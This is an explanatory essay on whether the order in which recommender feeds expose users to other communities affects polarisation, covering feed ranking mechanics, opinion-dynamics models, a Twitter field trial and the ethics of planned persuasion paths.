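# Echo chambers in recommender feeds, and whether the order of exposure to other communities reduces polarisation

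## The terms and the question

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all run one. For some twenty-five years critics have worried that personalised media, combined with people's preference for like-minded company, split the public into groups that seldom hear one another and grow further apart in their views. The usual remedy is to show people more of the other side. But the same posts from the same people might leave a population more or less divided depending on the order in which people see them.

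### Terms

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others who resemble them. A new parent who finds, a year later, that most of her friends are also parents is an ordinary case, and it needs no computer. When many people behave this way, a network develops clusters, which are groups with many ties inside them and few to the rest of the network. A cycling club whose members all follow each other online, and follow hardly anyone else, is a cluster. (In a clique, the extreme case, everyone has a tie to everyone.)

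An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already hold, whatever the cause. A family group chat in which everyone votes the same way and shares articles from the same side is an echo chamber, even though no algorithm sorts the messages. A filter bubble is the narrowed view of the world that algorithmic personalisation produces. Someone who watches two videos attacking a new cycle lane and then finds her home page full of them is in a filter bubble, even if she belongs to no group. The term "information bubble" covers both echo chambers and filter bubbles.

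Researchers often blur these terms, which affects their findings. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* and attributed much of the disagreement to measurement. Studies of homophily in online networks often support the idea of echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything a person reads and watches tend to challenge it. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may repost only one side's views but watch evening news that includes others.

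Polarisation also comes in two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues, as when one party's voters want to double a fuel tax and the other's want to abolish it. Affective polarisation is how much more people like their own group than the other. A father who would be upset if his daughter married a supporter of the other party shows affective polarisation, even if he and the son-in-law agree about the fuel tax. An intervention can change one kind without changing the other.

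### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined software that would read every newspaper and newswire and put together a personal edition for each reader, the "Daily Me". He saw it as a convenience, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered it a problem for democracy. *Republic.com* (Sunstein, 2001) described a reader who sees sports highlights only of her own teams and opinion columns only from writers she agrees with.

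Six years later Sunstein added that readers no longer had to design a Daily Me, because others could build it for them. In an essay on the University of Chicago Law School's site, he pointed to collaborative filtering, which recommends to a person what similar people have liked. To explain why he expected harm, he described a 2005 experiment in Colorado in which about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in like-minded groups of five or six. They discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes, and gave their opinions anonymously before and after. In almost every case people's positions were more extreme after the discussion, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

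Sunstein offered several explanations for the shift. Like-minded groups hear a lopsided set of arguments, and members adjust their views to look good to the others. He thought the most important explanation was probably that many people are unsure what they think, and agreement makes them more confident and therefore more extreme. He did not treat extremity as an error in itself, and said the antislavery and civil-rights movements had gained from it. The experiment studied conversation in a room rather than use of a feed, and because it compared views before and after a 15-minute talk, it cannot show how long the shift lasted.

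The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011) he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". His best-known example, which he retold on WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, concerns two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got investment information. This is an anecdote, but it shows how the worry had changed. Unlike Negroponte's software, which worked for the reader, the software that worried Pariser worked for a company, and the reader might not know that it was choosing anything.

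### How a feed works

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined five social media platforms and found that all of them build feeds in similar stages. The system selects candidate posts, ranks them, and assembles the feed.

Candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and, increasingly, from accounts she does not. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which covers posts from a user's own connections, a lightweight model first cuts the pool to about 500. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code X published in September 2025 and found that it gathers about 1,700 candidates each time a user opens the main feed.

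Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of several ways. X's 2025 code makes 15 such predictions per post. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute) explains that such models base their predictions on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Users' location and age matter mainly at the start, and after that their past activity on the platform matters most.

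The system then combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. This is engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply or keep watching. The weights strongly affect the order. According to one analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply on Twitter (now X) counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023. With those weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. A post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.20 and ranks below it. X's 2025 release omits the weights then in use.

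During assembly the system adjusts this order, for instance to avoid a run of posts by one author, and inserts advertisements. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026) by STRIPED, a public health training initiative at Harvard, describes a loop in which the platform predicts how a user will respond, shows posts, and learns from the user's scrolls, pauses and clicks. Facebook, for example, predicts whether a user will scroll past a friend's next post partly from how many times the user has scrolled quickly past that friend's posts in the past week.

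According to Narayanan, companies optimise feeds for engagement because they have no good way to connect their longer-term goals to a single decision about a single post, whereas a click arrives at once. Polarisation is also hard to connect to a single decision, because it builds up over months, if at all, and clicks don't measure it.

Every stage of this loop can reinforce a cluster. If a user's ties are homophilous, so are the candidates that come from them. Posts from strangers do not necessarily add variety, because the system also picks those by resemblance. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* bases its suggestions from outside a user's connections on what she has recently followed, liked or engaged with. X's 2025 code grouped about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, which it used both to find posts and to rank them. So a feed full of strangers may still contain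 little cross-cluster exposure, meaning exposure to people or content from other clusters. Prediction from similar users then favours whatever the cluster already likes. Ranking puts those posts at the top, where people look most. The user's reactions to them become the data for the next round, which cannot include clicks on posts she never saw.

None of this proves that the loop narrows anyone's politics. The communities in X's code are unlabelled and may reflect hobbies as much as opinions, and Bekavac and Mayer stress that code cannot show what effect a mechanism has on users. In the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, engagement history still drives both the search for posts and their ranking, according to X. Platforms also counteract the loop to some extent by varying authors and topics and by showing users unfamiliar material to learn whether they like it.

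Simulations of the loop do not settle the question either. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) models users who respond best to items that confirm their leanings. Recommendations inevitably narrow in this model, though more varied items and more social information reduce the effect. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop with Amazon data and found that each customer's choices became more varied while the range across all customers shrank. This result concerns shopping rather than politics, but it shows that individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that communities can drift apart even when each member sees diverse content, because members also influence one another.

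### Four meanings of sequencing

Sequencing means choosing the order of exposures while keeping their content and total amount fixed. The term can refer to at least four different things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Order of exposure can mean the order of items in one session, such as whether a reader sees a column she disagrees with before or after one she agrees with. Current feeds produce this order largely as a by-product of scoring. In X's 2026 code, the model scores each post independently of the other candidates, and only a later step lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. Facebook's feed avoids showing several videos in a row, which spaces out formats rather than viewpoints.

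Order can mean the sequence of phases over weeks, such as a month of mostly agreeable news followed by a month of mixed news, or the reverse. A phase gives users time to form habits and follow new accounts, whereas an effect within a session might be gone by the next morning.

Ties between accounts can be formed in different orders, just as posts can be shown in different orders. A platform that suggests accounts to follow could connect the moderate members of two clusters first and the hard-liners later, or start with the hard-liners. The same connections exist at the end either way.

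Finally, people use "order of exposure" to mean approaching distant views gradually rather than abruptly. A reader gets the same ten articles, but in order of their distance from her present view, starting with the closest, whether she reads them in an evening or over a year. In practice, a gradual programme can easily change the content too, for example by adding intermediate articles that the abrupt version lacks. Any benefit might then come from the extra articles rather than the order.

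### Order and amount

The question is whether the order in which two groups of people see a fixed collection of posts affects how far apart the groups are months later, in positions or in feelings. Everyone sees every post once, for the same length of time, and only the order varies.

The hard part of the question is whether the order of exposure still matters months later. Suppose opinions run from −1 to +1 and a person moves halfway towards every message she reads. Starting at 0, she reads a message at +1 and then one at −1, and ends at −0.25. In the reverse order she ends at +0.25. If she then reads the same further messages in either case, each one halves the gap of 0.5, and after five it is below 0.02. This is arithmetic, not a finding about people, but it shows that for the effect to last, an early exposure would have to change how she responds to later ones or what she goes on to see.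 The result would then be path-dependent, meaning that it would depend on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

A live feed makes the second route likely, since early clicks shape later posts. It also makes the route hard to study, because the content is no longer fixed once later posts differ. An experimenter can show everyone the same posts in different orders to test order alone, or let the feed respond and measure the combined effect of order and everything that follows from it.

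Adding diverse content to a feed also does not test the effect of order. The method in *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) changes which articles become candidates for recommendation. In its most aggressive setting, neutral political articles made up 52% of one user's recommendations and non-political ones fell to 41%. If readers of such a feed became less polarised, the cause could be the new articles, the loss of the old ones or the larger share of political articles.

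Reordering the posts in a feed can also change how much users see of other communities. Instagram reported that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that Narayanan uses to show how much ranking matters. Moving a post from fifth place to fiftieth therefore hides it from most people. Holding total exposure fixed does not isolate the effect of order either, because the kind of exposure can still vary. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) compares ways of curating a feed under a constant budget of attention, but they differ in how much of the contact with the other side involves views distant enough to repel users. In that model, which of two strategies performs better can also depend on the time horizon.

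There are three competing answers to the question. The first is to introduce opposing views gradually, starting with those closest to the user's own. This relies on bounded confidence, a modelling rule under which people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own, so a distant view shown too early has no effect. The second is to avoid contact between groups that are already hostile, because of repulsive influence, in which people move away from an opinion after encountering it. The third is that feeds matter little, because most separation between groups has other causes and reordering posts will not undo it. A separate proposal, bridging-based ranking, promotes content that wins approval from people who usually disagree, rather than changing the order of exposure.

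## The case for introducing opposing views step by step

The argument for gradual exposure assumes that people judge an opinion by its distance from their own. If a distant view would shift someone's opinion only after she had moved part of the way towards it, she has to see the views in between first.

### The latitude of acceptance

The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out this idea in 1961 as social judgement theory, in which an attitude is a range of positions rather than a single point. The latitude of acceptance contains the positions a person finds tolerable, and the latitude of rejection contains those they find objectionable. The person has no firm view on the positions in between. For example, a driver who wants the fuel tax left alone might tolerate a 10% rise, have no firm view on a 25% rise and strongly object to a doubling.

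In the 1960 essay *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif described taking a stand on a controversial issue as sorting other people's stands by their distance from one's own. He recalled a 1908 observation that people rank weights by how heavy they are but rank pieces of music by their own taste, and judging political positions is more like ranking music.

According to the theory, a message inside the latitude of acceptance shifts a person's attitude towards it. A message in the latitude of rejection has little influence and may seem more extreme than it is, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The ranges also differ between people. Carolyn Sherif and colleagues reported in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* (1973) that people who were more involved in an issue showed stronger contrast effects and changed their attitudes less after short messages.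 Feeds consist largely of short messages, so they may be least able to change the views of the committed partisans who worry critics most.

### How a threshold makes order last

Bounded confidence turns the latitude of acceptance into a number. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, trace the model to work by Ulrich Krause in 1997. In Krause's version, each person repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of her own. A version that suits a feed handles one message at a time. If x is the user's opinion and s is the position of the message, then:

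if |s − x| < ε, x becomes x + μ(s − x); otherwise x stays the same.

Here ε is the confidence threshold, and μ is the share of the gap that the user closes when she accepts a message.

Suppose 0 means leaving the fuel tax unchanged and 1 means doubling it. Ana and Ben both start at 0, with ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.5. They read the same three articles, which argue for rises of 20%, 35% and 50%. Ana starts with the article proposing the smallest rise and works up to the largest, while Ben reads them in reverse.

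| Step | Ana reads | Ana's opinion | Ben reads | Ben's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.3625 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each article is just close enough to Ana's view to count when she reads it, while Ben ignores two of his three. If both then read a steady stream of articles at 0.5, Ana moves towards 0.5, because she is only 0.1375 away. Ben is 0.4 away, so he stays at 0.10 however many he reads.

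Without the threshold, the same orders leave Ana at 0.3625 and Ben at 0.25, and the stream of articles at 0.5 then moves both toward 0.5. Each article halves the gap between them, so the order effect lasts only with the threshold.

Even with the threshold, whether the difference lasts depends on what Ben reads next. If he reads his three articles a second time, in the same falling order, he reaches 0.2125. The stream at 0.5 is then close enough to influence him, and he ends up where Ana does. So the order effect lasts only if the later feed has no moderate articles, which could happen on a platform that stops offering Ben the articles he ignored.

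Under this rule, the same three steps could also lead someone from a moderate group to an extreme one, so the argument that gradual exposure can persuade people implies that it can radicalise them too.

### When opinions decide who meets whom

In the bounded-confidence example, an early message changes how a person responds to later ones. Early opinions can also change whom she goes on to hear from. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, built a model of this feedback. The opinion xᵢ of user i changes over time according to:

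dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α xⱼ)

The sign of xᵢ gives the user's side, and its size gives her conviction. The term −xᵢ makes her opinion fade towards neutral when she has no contact with others. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 when user j influences her at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The tanh function caps the push from any one contact, and α is how controversial the issue is. Before multiplying by K, a contact with an opinion of 0.3 gives a push of about 0.72 when α is 3, but only 0.015 when α is 0.05. Two people on the same side therefore push each other away from neutral, while two people on opposite sides pull each other towards it.

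In the model, homophily means that users are more likely to contact people with similar opinions. The chance that one user contacts another is proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −β. With β = 3, a person whose opinion is twice as far away is one-eighth as likely to be contacted.

Baumann and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated users opinions spread evenly between −1 and +1 and found three outcomes. On an uncontroversial issue, everyone drifted to neutral. On a controversial issue without homophily, everyone ended up on one side, with opinions more extreme than any at the start. On a controversial issue with strong homophily, the population split into two opposed clusters. This split lasts for a finite time that grows at least exponentially with the homophily parameter β.

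The model also matched two patterns in Twitter debates about gun control, Obamacare and abortion: more active users held more extreme views, and users held views similar to those of the accounts they followed. The match is qualitative, and other mechanisms might produce the same patterns.

This model has no confidence threshold, so people on opposite sides influence each other when they meet, but they seldom meet. On its own, the model supports more contact across clusters but gives no reason to start with nearby views.

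### Random nudges

*Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab, 2022) tested the obvious remedy in such a model, which is to make users meet their opponents. When users' preference for similar contacts was sometimes reversed, the clusters survived, and many simulated populations became more polarised or moved entirely to one side.

They then added a "random dynamical nudge" to the equation. Each user receives a separate random sample of other people's opinions, for example 30 of them. The nudge is the difference between the sample's average and the whole population's average, multiplied by a strength D. A moderate strength (D = 3) turned two clusters into a single group centred near neutral. At D = 5, many users remained neutral, but more held extreme opinions than at D = 3. The effect faded soon after the nudge stopped. Even at moderate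 strength, the most extreme users tended to become more extreme.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nudge pushes opinions directly, by a random amount centred on zero. Currin and colleagues acknowledge that it is designed to distribute opinions around the middle. The result doesn't show whether a real person would react this way to a sample of strangers' views.

In *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2022) changed users' contacts rather than their opinions. In their version of the Baumann model, an active user meets a randomly chosen person with probability p and otherwise chooses by similarity. With p = 0.01, the two clusters merged into one moderate group. Well above that level, most simulated populations ended up wholly on one side, which Pal and colleagues call radicalisation. Strong nudges in the other study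 instead spread opinions towards both extremes. Pal and colleagues found that nudging only part of the population could reduce the risk of radicalisation.

Both studies vary the strength of an intervention rather than the order of exposures, but one result bears on timing. Currin and colleagues also tested their nudge in a model with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The nudge could prevent separate clusters from forming if it was applied from the start. In a population that had already split after 5,000 steps, it took far longer to work and sometimes failed, in simulations of up to 50,000 steps. This fits the idea that distant groups become hard to reach once no one holds views between theirs. But the populations also received different total amounts of nudging, so the comparison does not isolate timing.

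### Recommenders that shape opinions

Other models include the recommender. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users who each watch one item at a time, as on TikTok. A user may like or dislike the item, and she watches more of it if it is on her side. With their settings, a user with an opinion of 0.5 watches about 78% of an item at 0.5 and 22% of an item at −0.5. The more she watches, the further her opinion moves towards the item, though her starting opinion still pulls it back slightly. The recommender scores each available stance by her past likes and viewing, and by its recent popularity among all users.

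Davidson and Ye changed three features of the system, with 50 runs for each setting:

- **How strictly the recommender favours its top-scoring items.** Strict favouring polarised a population that started out mostly moderate. One measure of the spread of opinions rose by 34%. A population that was already split became slightly less polarised.
- **How many stances are available.** With only the two extremes on offer, both kinds of population split sharply. Adding one neutral stance drew most users to the middle. With 11 or more stances, opinions changed little, because almost everyone could find content close to her starting view.
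- **How much general popularity counts.** When it had more than half the weight, a neutral item usually went viral and polarisation fell. The model has a single popularity score for the whole population, so opposing camps cannot have viral hits of their own.

None of these tests the order of exposure. The result for two and three stances still matters for gradual exposure, since a feed cannot lead people through intermediate views that nobody is posting. There is also a hint of path dependence, because when the recommender counted only the latest round of likes, whichever item was ahead after one step dominated from then on.

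Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, designed a recommender that targets an opinion slightly different from the user's own. It averages the opinions of everyone within d steps of her in the social network and recommends the five content creators whose opinions are closest to that average. With d = 0, the average is her own opinion. With d = 1, it includes the people who influence her directly, with d = 2 the people who influence them, and so on.

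In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 produced tight clusters of users around particular creators. Setting d = 6 broke up the clusters but gave users content far from their tastes. At d = 3, clustering fell sharply while satisfaction, measured by how close content is to the user's opinion, stayed high. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the system on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but they assigned artificial opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same community.

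This design resembles gradual exposure because it favours content a moderate distance away, and the target moves as the user's network moves. But d stays fixed throughout each run, so the study varies diversity but not order. A test of order could raise d from 0 to 6 during some runs, lower it from 6 to 0 during others, and compare the results.

Control theorists have studied similar systems. In a simple model in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a user who sees only content that matches her side moves to an extreme, and occasional random items prevent this. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, calculate recommendations from users' current opinions and penalise both polarisation and moving people's opinions far from where they would have been without the recommender. If the reward for engagement is too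 large, the system can become unstable. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), develops similar feedback rules for several topics at once. In this work, the order of recommendations results from the feedback, and the designer does not set it separately.

### Planning the path

Early proposals for reducing polarisation focused on choosing what to recommend and to whom. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016) drew on earlier findings that extreme recommendations might fail and that people in the middle are easier to convince, and then looked for the best people to connect. *Exposing Twitter Users to Contrarian News* (2017) ranked articles by several factors, including how much they might reduce a user's polarisation and how likely the user was to accept them. These two factors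 conflict. A gradual path is meant to solve that problem, but neither system plans one.

Three later recommenders are designed around the order in which items are shown. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) builds an "influence path", a sequence of items that leads smoothly from a user's present interests to a target chosen by the system's operator. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) picks one item at a time, weighing how likely the user is to accept it against how far it would move her towards the target. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) uses a large language model to plan the path. All three aim to interest the user in a particular item, not to reduce polarisation. They also choose the intermediate items, so a successful path would not show that the same items would have failed in another order.

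Hegselmann and colleagues come closest to modelling planned political persuasion. In their "campaign problem", a campaigner states one opinion per round to a group of voters, who also influence one another. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible inside a target range by a fixed date. Under bounded confidence, she can eventually convince everyone, provided the voters and the target all lie at least ε from the ends of the scale. Hegselmann and colleagues prove that this takes at most (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds for n voters, or about 155 rounds for 11 voters with ε = 0.15.

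The proof gives a simple example of gradual persuasion. While the voters' opinions are spread out, the campaigner keeps stating an opinion exactly ε away from that of the voter at one end, which is the most distant opinion she will still take into account. This draws her towards the others. Once all the voters' opinions have come together, the campaigner leads them to the target as a group.

Finding the fastest plan is much harder. One test case had 11 voters spread evenly across the whole scale, with three in the target range at the start. The best ten-round plan convinced all 11. The best plans found for seven, eight and nine rounds each convinced eight, and nobody could establish whether better ones existed.

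A platform can also plan how strongly users are connected, instead of which messages they see. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (2024) uses a smoothed version of bounded confidence to study how strengthening and weakening connections over time can steer a population towards a target opinion. The best strategies it found switch abruptly between the strongest available adjustments, so the best way to manage a network may be abrupt even where opinions move gradually. This work varies the timing of connections, but the aim is again a chosen opinion.

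### A trial on Twitter

All of these results come from models. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) tested a gradual approach on real people in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*. They recruited 1,336 Twitter users who had posted anti-immigration messages and agreed to follow one of three automated accounts. One account argued for immigration every day for three months. Another used "pacing and leading": it posted against immigration for a month, expressed doubts for a month, and then argued in favour for a month. The third, a control, posted nothing. The two active accounts also regularly liked the posts of half their followers.

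The researchers measured how often the followers' tweets contained the word "illegals". In the second month, the word appeared in 0.16% of tweets by people who received the gradual treatment with likes, compared with 0.39% for constant arguing with likes and 0.21% for the control group. The gap between the two treatments shrank in the third month. Without likes, the gradual treatment did no better than arguing, and did significantly worse in the first and third months. A month after the accounts went silent, the four treatment groups no longer differed from one another, and all of them used the word more than the control group.

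This is weak support for gradual exposure. It worked only in combination with likes, and its advantage did not last. The trial also did not isolate the effect of order, because the gradual account posted a month of anti-immigration material that the arguing account never posted. Yang and colleagues note that the moderate posts might have worked without the first month of posts. Each message strategy had only one account, so some of the difference could come from the accounts themselves.

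### Where the case is weakest

The biggest weakness is the assumption that views stop influencing people beyond a fixed distance from their own. Social judgement theory makes it plausible that people discount distant views, but a sharp cut-off at the same distance for everyone is a modelling convenience. Davidson and Ye use a softer rule, in which users watch less of what they oppose but still move towards it. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), people move away from content they dislike, so too large a step does harm instead of merely failing. That would strengthen the case for small steps, but it would also make it more important to judge their size correctly.

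Users can also leave. *Influential Recommender System* assumes for simplicity that they accept every recommendation. In the Twitter trial, only about 19% of the people the accounts approached followed them back, so most of the intended audience never received any treatment. The risk that users will leave is a reason to prefer gentle steps to abrupt ones, and platforms have their own reasons to avoid content that drives users away. But a gradual path also takes longer, which gives people more chances to drop out before they reach the views it was meant to introduce.

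The step-by-step approach also depends on knowing users' opinions, but a platform records only their clicks and viewing times. If Ana had really started at −0.12, wanting a 12% cut in the fuel tax, all three articles in the example would have been outside her threshold and the ordered path would have had no effect. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a recommender can work out a user's initial preferences from her reactions, but in their model every item shown to learn those preferences also changes them. Random nudges avoid some of this difficulty because they can work without tracking each person's opinion.

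Small errors can ruin an elaborate plan. Hegselmann and colleagues found a campaign that appeared to convince 10 of their 11 voters, but when they recalculated it with exact fractions, it convinced only 4. Tiny rounding errors had put some voters on the wrong side of the threshold. Such borderline cases were unusually common because the voters were evenly spaced, but a platform's estimates of opinion would contain errors far larger than a computer's rounding.

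### Is a planned path manipulation?

If a platform could overcome all these problems, it would be choosing what a person reads today in order to change what she believes next month. Dean and Morgenstern, drawing on earlier criticism of recommenders that shift their users' preferences, propose the opposite goal. Their system earns reward by keeping a user's preferences close to where they started. This protects her from being steered, but the system also loses reward if she changes her mind for good reasons.

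Hegselmann and colleagues respond to the objection by pointing out that their campaigner can only state opinions in public, and that a health agency promoting measles vaccination faces the same planning problem as a propagandist. They also argue that the public is better protected if it knows what such campaigns can do. They admit that their campaigner chooses opinions for their effect, regardless of truth, and suggest that she could be limited to stating opinions close to her own.

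Their defence works better for a campaigner than for a feed. Voters can recognise a campaign and look for other sources. Someone scrolling a feed doesn't know that the fourth article is there to prepare her for the ninth, and she may have no easy way to see what the system left out. The objection is to a hidden goal that somebody else has chosen, not to ordering itself, since every teacher puts easier material first. By that standard, the influence paths in the recommender papers are manipulative if users do not know about them. The Twitter trial involved more deception, because its gradual account pretended to share its followers' views and did not reveal that it was automated.

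A platform could meet much of the objection by letting users choose. A reader might ask for the best arguments against her view of the fuel tax, starting with the mildest, and be able to see the whole list and skip ahead. Applying the same sequence to everyone in order to reduce polarisation would be harder to justify, because the platform would have to decide where people should end up. Even steering them towards the middle favours a position. Currin and colleagues, whose nudge does this, note that on issues such as vaccines and climate change the facts support only one side.

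## The case that contact drives hostile groups further apart

The case against contact assumes repulsive influence rather than bounded confidence, so a view that is too distant pushes the reader away instead of leaving her unmoved. In the fuel-tax example, Ben read the article proposing the largest rise first and ended at 0.10. Suppose instead that any article at least 0.4 away from his view pushes him away by a fifth of the distance. The article proposing a 50% rise moves him from 0 to −0.10, so he now wants a 10% cut. The 35% article is then 0.45 away and moves him to −0.19. The mildest article, which he would have accepted at the start, is now 0.39 away, and he ignores it. Ana, who read the same articles in the opposite order, still ends at 0.3625.

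Under the milder rule, Ben could catch up by rereading his articles. Under this rule, rereading them pushes him further away, and so does a steady stream of articles at 0.5.

If contact with distant views pushes people further away, the order of exposure matters more, but a gradual approach isn't always best. When two groups are already hostile and nobody holds a view between theirs, the feed has no nearby view to show first. The safest course may then be to keep the groups apart.

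### Two cliques that oppose each other

*The interplay between conformity and anticonformity and its polarizing effect on society* (Siedlecki, Szwabiński and Weron, 2016) models two such groups. Each group is a clique of N people, and each person is either for or against some proposal. A share L of the N² possible links between the cliques exists. With N = 100 and L = 0.4, there are 4,000 cross-links, and each person has 99 links inside their own clique and an average of 40 to the other.

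People conform to their own clique and oppose the other one. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It picks one person at random.
2. It picks q of her neighbours at random.
3. Each neighbour sends her a signal. If he belongs to her clique, the signal is his opinion. If he belongs to the other clique, the signal is the opposite of his opinion.
4. If all q signals agree, she adopts the opinion they point to. Otherwise she keeps her own.

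Suppose q = 4 and a woman opposes a new tram line. The simulation picks three supporters from her own clique and one opponent from the other. All four signals count in favour of the tram, so she becomes a supporter. If the neighbour from the other clique had also been a supporter, his signal would have counted against the tram, and she would not have changed her mind.

The unanimity requirement comes from conformity experiments such as Solomon Asch's in the 1950s, in which people were much better at resisting a majority when one other person agreed with them. The rule of opposition has weaker support, and Siedlecki and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute it.

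A year later, Krueger, Szwabiński and Weron (2017), in *Conformity, Anticonformity and Polarization of Opinions*, turned the simulation into a pair of equations. They replaced the fixed links with a probability p that any given contact is with the other clique:

p = L/(1 + L)

Let x be the share of one clique that supports the proposal, and y the share of the other. For very large cliques, the shares change as follows:

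x′ = (1 − x)((1 − p)x + p(1 − y))^q − x((1 − p)(1 − x) + py)^q

y′ = (1 − y)((1 − p)y + p(1 − x))^q − y((1 − p)(1 − y) + px)^q

Here x′ is the change in x per round, in which each person has one turn on average. In the first equation, (1 − p)x + p(1 − y) is the chance that one contact signals in favour, either as a supporter from the person's own clique or as an opponent from the other. Raising this to the power q gives the chance that all q contacts signal in favour, and 1 − x is the share of people who could still switch to supporting. The second half subtracts those who switch the other way.

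### Linking groups before or after they decide

Siedlecki and colleagues compared two starting points. As an illustration, the fans of two rival football clubs might each have a forum where they discuss a proposed tram line. In the first case, both forums come to support the tram separately, before anyone links them. In the second, the forums are already linked when the city proposes the tram, and opinion in each is evenly mixed.

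In the first scenario, with q = 4, both cliques kept supporting the tram while L was below about 0.4. Above that level, one clique always turned against it, although everyone had agreed at the start. The threshold is fairly high because at L = 0.4, about 29% of a person's contacts are with the rival group. Among the US political blogs of 2004, the paper's example of a divided network, fewer than 10% of links crossed between liberals and conservatives.

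In the second scenario, the cliques usually ended up on opposite sides even when they had few links, and above a threshold lower than 0.4 they always did. In the equations with q = 3 and p = 0.2, when both cliques start close to an even split, a small difference between them doubles about every 1.4 rounds, whereas a small lean that both share takes about 3.5 rounds to double. Chance produces some of each at the start, and the difference usually outgrows the shared lean, so the cliques end up on opposite sides.

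Both scenarios have the same people and eventually the same links, but the outcome depends on whether the groups are connected before or after they make up their minds. This would suggest letting hostile groups decide before connecting them.

But the comparison favours the first scenario by assuming that both groups settled on the same view. If each had settled by chance, half of all pairs would have started with opposite views and kept them. Waiting to link the groups would then produce agreement half the time rather than every time. This is still better than linking them while opinions are mixed, which produced agreement in fewer than half of the runs. The advantage of waiting is smallest when there are very few links, because nearly separate groups also decide almost independently.

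Waiting works better on questions that most groups would answer the same way. If each clique has a 90% chance of deciding in favour, two separate cliques agree 82% of the time. Mixed opinions are also less dangerous when both groups lean the same way from the start. Krueger and colleagues tested more than 10,000 combinations of starting shares and found that, at p = 0.2, a fairly large range of them led to agreement.

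This is also hard to read as an effect of order alone, because groups that connect later have had less contact in total. To keep the total equal, a platform would have to add the missing contact afterwards, and if that pushed L above 0.4, it would destroy the agreement that waiting was meant to protect.

### Why reducing contact may not undo a split

With q = 3, the model has a threshold at p = 0.267, which corresponds to L of about 0.36. Krueger and colleagues examined one case on each side of it.

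At p = 0.2, agreement and polarisation are both stable. If both cliques support the tram, a supporter turns against it only when all three of her contacts come from the other clique, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of happening each round. A lone dissenter returns to the majority when all three of his contacts come from his own clique, which has a 51% chance (0.8³). Dissent therefore stays at about 2% in each clique.

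At p = 0.4, only polarisation is stable. A supporter now has a 6.4% chance of turning against the tram each round, and a lone dissenter has only a 22% chance of returning. As dissenters accumulate, three members of the same clique rarely agree. Eventually, one clique has more dissenters than the other by chance. Its dissent strengthens support in the rival clique, and that support drives more of the first clique's members into opposition.

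A complete split, however, is stable at every level of contact. Suppose everyone in clique A supports the tram and everyone in clique B opposes it. A member of A gets signals in favour from her own clique, and she also treats B's opposition as a signal in favour. Nobody in either clique receives a signal to switch, even if contact falls to p = 0.2 or to zero.

If two groups agree about the tram at p = 0.2 and a platform raises their contact to 0.4 until they split, the groups stay split when the platform lowers contact back to 0.2. Krueger and colleagues do not run this experiment, but the result follows from their equations. This is an example of path dependence, since whether the groups agree depends on their past contact as well as its present level.

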